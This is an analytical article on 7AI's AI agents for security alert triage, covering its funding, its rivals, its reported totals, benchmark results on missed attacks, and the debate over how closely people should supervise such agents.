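An agent can have a high agreement rate and still miss attacks, because most alerts are harmless. Suppose a team compares verdicts on 1,000 alerts, five of which are real attacks. An agent that marked every alert benign would agree with a perfect analyst 99.5% of the time and miss every attack. The team should therefore measure agreement separately on the alerts that its analysts judged malicious. But five attacks are too few to estimate reliably how often the agent misses them. An agent that misses one attack in five, on average, would still catch all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Div makes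 a related point when he writes that an agent can process a million alerts and still fail by getting "the wrong one wrong".

Changes to detection rules may need more care than automated fixes, although Div places them later. When an agent wrongly closes an alert, it leaves a record that somebody can reopen. If agents close several such alerts and then recommend narrowing the rule that raised them, the next attack of that kind may raise no alert, leaving no investigation to check. In Div's version the agents only recommend these changes, so a person can refuse them.

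As the agents move through the stages, people go from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". With a person in the loop, an agent needs approval before it can end the salesperson's session, so the session stays open if the supervisor is at lunch. With a person on the loop, the agent ends the session without waiting, and a supervisor can step in or reverse the decision.

The case for being on the loop is speed, given CrowdStrike's breakout times. But when an agent acts in 21 seconds, nobody can usefully step in first, so supervision largely means undoing mistakes. In *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security* (Zorz, 2026), Google Cloud's security chief, Chris Betz, proposed that a person should be able to understand any defensive decision in 60 seconds and reverse it in 30. That standard could work well when an agent has ended a session or isolated a laptop. It helps much less when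 an agent has marked a real attack as benign, because nobody knows there is anything to reverse.

### Gartner's case against full autonomy

Gartner's December 2024 note *There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC* advised security leaders to use AI for "augmentation, not complete replacement", according to the summary on Riedel Networks' *Predict 2025* page. In Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025), Gartner analyst Pete Shoard explained that complete automation would require flawless accuracy, which nobody can achieve, and that by the time a team has automated one thing, ten new problems have appeared.

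The accuracy argument sets too high a standard, because human analysts make mistakes too and a company could sensibly prefer agents that made fewer. Shoard's point about change is stronger, because somebody has to notice when the company buys a new system or attackers switch methods. Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud said at a Gartner conference in June 2025 that much of the work depends on "tribal knowledge" that nobody has written down. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he had seen models recommend actions that made no sense for the network. 7AI's stored company knowledge partly addresses this problem, but people still have to correct it.

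Gartner has since put more weight on how companies should use these tools. In its list of trends for 2026, Gartner (2026) accepted that AI improves triage and investigation, but warned of staffing pressures and a need for new skills. Gartner has not become much more optimistic about results. It forecasts that 70% of SOCs will pilot AI agents but only 15% will see results, according to the headline of Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026), an article sponsored by 7AI's competitor Prophet Security.

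This counts against 7AI's white paper more than against Div, who agrees that people will stay. Div and Gartner disagree about what role people should have. Gartner recommends "human-in-the-loop frameworks", while Div wants people on the loop once the agents have earned that trust. Div's position seems reasonable for routine false positives, since a person who has to approve every closure will soon become the bottleneck again. Gartner's is safer for actions that could stop a business from operating.

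### Where senior analysts will come from

Shoard also predicted that 75% of SOC teams would see their basic analysis skills erode by 2030. Some analysts already report the problem. In *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*, Muncaster (2026) reported on a survey by the security automation company Swimlane of 500 security professionals and leaders at American and British organisations that use AI. While 88% said AI had improved their job satisfaction, 24% said it had limited their ability to build skills. The skills finding is stronger evidence than the satisfaction finding because Swimlane benefits when users are happy with automation.

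In the same survey, 47% of respondents expected AI to make the profession harder to enter: 37% expected higher requirements for entry-level roles, and 10% expected fewer chances for juniors to gain experience. Swimlane asked people already working in security about their expectations, so the results don't show how many people were hired or how many applicants failed to get in.

If security teams employed fewer junior analysts, fewer people would gain the experience needed for senior roles. In *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, Gartner analysts D'Hoinne and Shoard predict that a third of senior SOC roles will be vacant by 2028, and say that automation reduces junior roles while increasing reliance on senior staff. This complicates Div's founding argument, which relies partly on the shortage of security staff, because his agents could relieve the shortage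 in tier one but worsen it in tier three.

The vendors reply that juniors will learn by checking the agents' work. Brett Candon of Dropzone AI told Poireault that beginners would become "tier-1.5 analysts", who audit AI investigations from their first day. Titus thinks beginners can learn the basics faster by analyzing those investigations. Betz, speaking to Zorz, would have juniors verify automated actions, set "strategic doctrine" and define the company's appetite for risk, though the last two are unusual tasks for a beginner.

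Checking investigations is the more plausible way to train junior analysts, because a good worked example can teach a lot. But a junior who has never investigated an alert alone may not notice a necessary query that the agent failed to run. Titus would still keep some tier-one analysts, because someone has to do the work if the AI stops working.

### When supervision becomes a formality

People on the loop are useful only if they keep checking the agents' work. In the 2026 survey by the security training institute SANS, 79% of SOCs used AI tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow, according to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* page. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, concludes that the biggest AI risk is an analyst who trusts confident-sounding output from a bad tool. Muncaster reported that 92% of respondents in Swimlane's survey were confident they could spot an incorrect or incomplete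 AI recommendation, though this doesn't show that they would.

Div's own story about trust shows how attention can fade. After weeks of finding no mistakes, his customers' analysts had a sensible reason to trust the agents, but people in that position also learn to stop looking. Volume makes this worse, because even at Betz's 60 seconds per case, a supervisor would need almost 17 hours to review 1,000 investigations.

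Cybersecurity Dive reported that Gartner's Dennis Xu doubted employees would ever catch up with the agents and suggested using agents to monitor other agents. This would handle the volume, but two agents built on the same language model may make the same mistake.

A company that already re-checks a random sample of closed alerts could add a few staged attacks and have junior analysts investigate the whole set by hand before they see the agents' verdicts. The juniors would get the practice that tier one used to provide, and the staged attacks would show how often the agents miss something. This would take up some of the hours the agents had saved. The company would also have to keep doing it after it had come to trust the agents, whereas Div's sequence puts the re-checking at the start.

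## Who funded 7AI, and the evidence on its agents' performance

7AI had raised $36 million from the venture capital firms Greylock Partners, Spark Capital and CRV by the time it launched in February 2025, Kovacs reported in *7AI Launches With $36 Million in Seed Funding for Agentic Security Platform*. In December 2025, it raised another $130 million in a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round. Index Ventures led the round, joined by the earlier investors and the investment firm Blackstone. 7AI said the round valued it at $700 million, according to CRN's *7AI Raises $130M To Boost Agentic-Powered Security Operations*. Alspach's October 2026 CRN interview with Div mentions no later round.

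Index explained its decision in *Security's Agentic Era Starts Here*, which begins with Div, whom the firm had known for about a decade and trusted instinctively, and then describes an area with "a combined spend of over $100 billion waiting to be transformed". Index does not break that figure down, but it must cover far more than sorting alerts, so the firm was betting that 7AI would take over much of companies' security spending. Index partner Shardul Shah, who joined 7AI's board, also pointed to large customers getting results within weeks. Blackstone worked with 7AI as a design partner before it invested.

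7AI wrongly called the round the largest Series A in cybersecurity history. Transmit Security, which sells software for logging in without a password, raised $543 million in its Series A in 2021, more than four times as much. Kovacs, in *Passwordless Authentication Firm Transmit Security Raises $543 Million*, noted that Transmit had made the same claim. Transmit had grown without outside investors until then, so 7AI might have had a case for a record among young companies, but it did not claim that narrower record.

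### A crowded field

Bob Ackerman, a venture capitalist who specialises in security, called 7AI's performance claims impressive but said they "aren't unique". He told SC Media that high expectations in a crowded market could leave companies with too much money, inflated valuations and little to set them apart (*Cybersecurity startup 7AI raises record $130M to scale agentic AI*).

Investors kept paying similar prices in 2026. Tenex raised $250 million in March at a valuation of more than $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools* (2026). Exaforce raised $125 million in May at a reported valuation of $725 million. SiliconANGLE's *Agentic SOC startup Exaforce closes $125M round at reported $725M valuation* (2026) attributes that valuation to TechCrunch, and Exaforce did not confirm it.

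Two smaller rivals offer features that 7AI also advertises, which supports Ackerman's point about differentiation. Mate Security, which raised $35 million in July, builds its agents around a store of knowledge about each customer, according to Adebayo's *Mate Security crosses $50M in funding* (2026). Mave raised $28 million in October for AI that investigates alerts without making customers centralise their data, according to Orbach's *Cyber startup Mave raises $28 million Series A to automate threat investigations* (2026).

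Exaforce disagrees with 7AI's design. It links events, accounts and permissions as the data arrives, and argues that agents which gather this context after an alert may need hundreds of queries per investigation. If that is right, 7AI's approach of "going to the data" saves on storage but makes each investigation slower. Exaforce, also a vendor with a product to sell, claims that its own agents answer questions in under a minute.

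Div told CRN in April that 7AI "for sure" had the most revenue in its field, but he didn't give a figure. He wants to build a company the size of Palo Alto Networks or CrowdStrike. The $700 million valuation shows that experienced investors thought he had a chance, but it is poor evidence that the agents work. Investors once valued Cybereason at about ten times its 2023 price.

### The results 7AI reports

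Div presented the money as a consequence of results. In *302 Days from Stealth to the Largest Cybersecurity Series A in History* (2025), he wrote that 7AI had launched with conviction but without proof, and then, "Today, we have proof." The company has published these totals:

| Date | Reported total |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 178,000 alerts investigated; 68,000 hours saved, worth $3.4 million |
| December 2025 | 2.5 million alerts processed; 650,000 investigations; "up to 95-99%" of false positives eliminated |
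| Undated sales listing | 3.8 million alerts; 945,000 investigations; 236 analyst-years saved, worth $27.2 million |
| July 2026 | More than 7 million investigations |

TechIntelPro published the July 2025 totals, and 7AI (2025) gave the December ones in its funding announcement. The undated listing is on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's store for business software. *7AI Launches First Formal Channel Program To Drive Agentic SOC With Partners* (Alspach, 2026) reported the latest total, which also came from 7AI.

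These numbers are good evidence that large organisations use the product. Investigations rose more than tenfold in under eight months, which is hard to explain by a few customers running trials, unless 7AI changed what it counts as an investigation. The numbers don't show whether the investigations reached the right answer.

7AI probably calculated the savings it reports by multiplying its investigation count by an assumed time. Its July 2025 figures of 68,000 hours and $3.4 million saved over 178,000 alerts work out to about 23 minutes per alert and exactly $50 an hour. The AWS listing fits a formula even more closely. If each of the 945,000 investigations saved half an hour, and an analyst works 2,000 hours a year, the total is 236 analyst-years, the figure listed.

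The listing assumes that agents save half an hour per investigation, the low end of the 30 minutes to two and a half hours that 7AI says customers report. But the formula also counts time savings for alerts that nobody would have opened. A team that used to ignore low-priority alerts saves no time when agents investigate them, although the team may be safer.

DXC's security chief, Michael Baker, gave CRN more specific results. He said 7AI had automated 50% of the work DXC's SOC used to do by hand, and that the team was 80% quicker to pick up and triage a ticket. The 50% is far below "95-99%", but both could be true because the remaining alerts may take up most of the analysts' time. Baker's figures don't measure whether the verdicts were correct.

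DXC is also a reseller, with a security service built on 7AI's agents, and Blackstone is both a customer and an investor, so both companies benefit commercially when 7AI looks good. They also rely on the agents to protect their own systems, which gives them a reason to find out if the agents perform badly. Their endorsements are useful evidence, but an endorsement from a customer with no stake in 7AI's sales would be stronger.

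### A month of 10,000 alerts

None of the published totals includes missed attacks. Suppose a company receives 10,000 alerts in a month, and 20 of them come from real attacks. If the agents remove 99% of the false positives, analysts have about 100 harmless alerts to review instead of 9,980. If the agents also wrongly close 5% of the real alerts, one real alert is among the nearly 9,900 they close. 7AI could still advertise the 99% figure even if the agents had closed all 20 real alerts.

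The company would have trouble finding the mistake. If it re-checked 500 closed alerts at random, it would have about a 5% chance of finding it. A trial before buying would not help much either, because 7AI says its trials take a week, and this company would see about five real alerts in that time.

Staging attacks is the practical way to get enough cases. If the agents caught all 59 staged attacks, the company could be 95% confident that the agents miss fewer than one in twenty (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048), provided the staged attacks resembled real ones. If the agents missed even one, the company would need to stage more attacks to reach the same confidence.

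Div agrees in 7AI's reply to Brockman, where one of his three lessons is "Verdicts matter more than volume". By that standard, the millions of alerts in 7AI's announcements are weak evidence of the agents' performance. The customers who check the agents against their best analysts must know how often the two agree. With their permission, 7AI could publish the agreement rate for alerts that the analysts judged malicious, which would be better evidence than all the totals in the table.

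### What benchmarks have found

Several research groups have tested language models on similar work, though not 7AI's agents. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to tier-one triage, described in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded activity through a SIEM and took 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from attacks. An agent received one alert at a time, searched the logs for evidence, and then had to dismiss the alert or pass it to an analyst.

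The researchers tested five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Every design missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%. The simplest design, which made a few searches and then decided, did best overall. Judging by its scores, it escalated only one of the 1,022 harmless alerts. A vendor could truthfully advertise that agent as removing 99.9% of false positives, even though it dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts.

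The agents often made mistakes when a search found nothing. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The agents tended to treat an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless, though it may only mean that they searched for the wrong thing. Asking an agent to review its own work made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

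Tsegai and colleagues built a system called AIDA to address these failures. One agent investigates and commits to a verdict. A second, which sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps, and a third makes the decision. To close an alert, AIDA needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a sufficiently complete search. AIDA missed seven attack alerts, or 3.1%, and escalated only 12 harmless ones. At about 11 cents an alert, the month of 10,000 alerts would cost roughly $1,100.

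The number of agents may have mattered less than the rules for handling evidence. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, AIDA's investigating agent working alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full team. It raised five false alarms, compared with the team's one, and used less than a fifth as much text. 7AI promotes its platform's dozens of specialist agents, but a buyer would learn more by asking what an agent must find before it can close an alert.

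AIDA's score is somewhat suspect because the test was unusually easy. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. A one-line playbook that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught more attacks than AIDA did, with no false alarms. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using other alerts from the same recording. In a test of 337 alerts from a different recording, AIDA missed one of the 20 attack alerts, which is the 5% miss rate used in the invented month.

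The poor results for the five ordinary designs need a discount too. Most of the attack alerts came from someone probing a website, and missing one of those is less serious than missing an intruder who is already inside. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, show how much the model can matter. They staged eight attacks on a fictional company's Microsoft cloud systems and wrote 589 test questions whose answers lay in 57 tables of logs. An agent might start from one alert and have to find the account or address behind a later stage of the attack. The scoring gave partial credit for useful findings along the way:

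| Model | Average score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.338 |
| o3 | 0.456 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.582 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 |

The best two models in the table date from late 2025, and their successors would probably do better. Still, Claude Opus 4.5 fell well short of a full score, although it started each investigation with the information that there was something to find. A triage agent doesn't have that information, and most of the alerts it investigates involve no threat.

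Models do much better when they are given the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly classified 48 of 50 attack alerts and all 50 harmless ones. Tsegai and colleagues note that this benchmark supplies the relevant recording of network traffic with each alert, so the model does not have to find it. They also note that another well-known benchmark, CyberSOCEval, covers malware analysis and reports about attackers, so it is less relevant to triage.

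The comparison is rough, because the tests used different models and different alerts, but it suggests that finding the evidence is a large part of the difficulty. That somewhat supports 7AI's approach of connecting agents to many systems and storing company knowledge, which Tsegai and colleagues say could resolve alerts that are ambiguous from the logs alone. 7AI's platform should therefore do better than a model on its own, but only a test of 7AI's agents could show how much better.

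### Analysts with and without an agent

In a controlled study, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, randomly assigned 148 people with security experience to investigate two alerts either by hand or with an AI agent from another company, Dropzone AI. One alert concerned unauthorised access to cloud storage and the other a series of failed logins. Dropzone supported the project and is a corporate member of the alliance, but the alliance says the company had no influence on the content.

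The people using the agent finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. Random assignment makes it unlikely that these large differences arose because faster analysts preferred AI. The quality of their work also declined less, with completeness scores falling 16% between the two investigations, compared with 29% for people working by hand.

The accuracy result is less clear. The alliance's press release says the assisted group was 22% to 29% more accurate, but Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) puts its accuracy at 97%, against 86% for the unassisted group, on the first alert and 85% against 81% on the second. The two sets of figures may measure different things. If the groups were equal in size, the gap on the second alert is about three people and could easily be due to chance.

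This is better evidence than any vendor's running total, but it supports only part of Div's case. The participants made the final judgement, so the study tested an agent assisting a person. It also used alerts that somebody had already escalated as probably malicious. An agent that helps an analyst examine a suspicious login may still be bad at deciding which of 10,000 alerts analysts can ignore.

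### OpenAI's own alerts

OpenAI's use of AI for almost all of its initial triage is evidence from real operations, and Div treats it as decisive. But "triaged" can mean anything from ranking alerts by urgency to closing them, and Brockman does not say how many the AI closes. He advises other companies to leave automatic closure until last. He also writes that the agents in the July incident got into OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, but he does not say whether AI triage raised the alarm.

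OpenAI's example is also a commercial problem for 7AI. Brockman advises security teams to start with a general-purpose agent, such as OpenAI's Codex, and add their own instructions and access to logs. A company with good engineers could try that before paying a specialist such as 7AI. According to TechIntelPro, 7AI's platform runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so OpenAI's experience is encouraging about the technology 7AI buys. But it is much weaker evidence about what 7AI adds, which is what customers pay for and the basis of the company's $700 million valuation.
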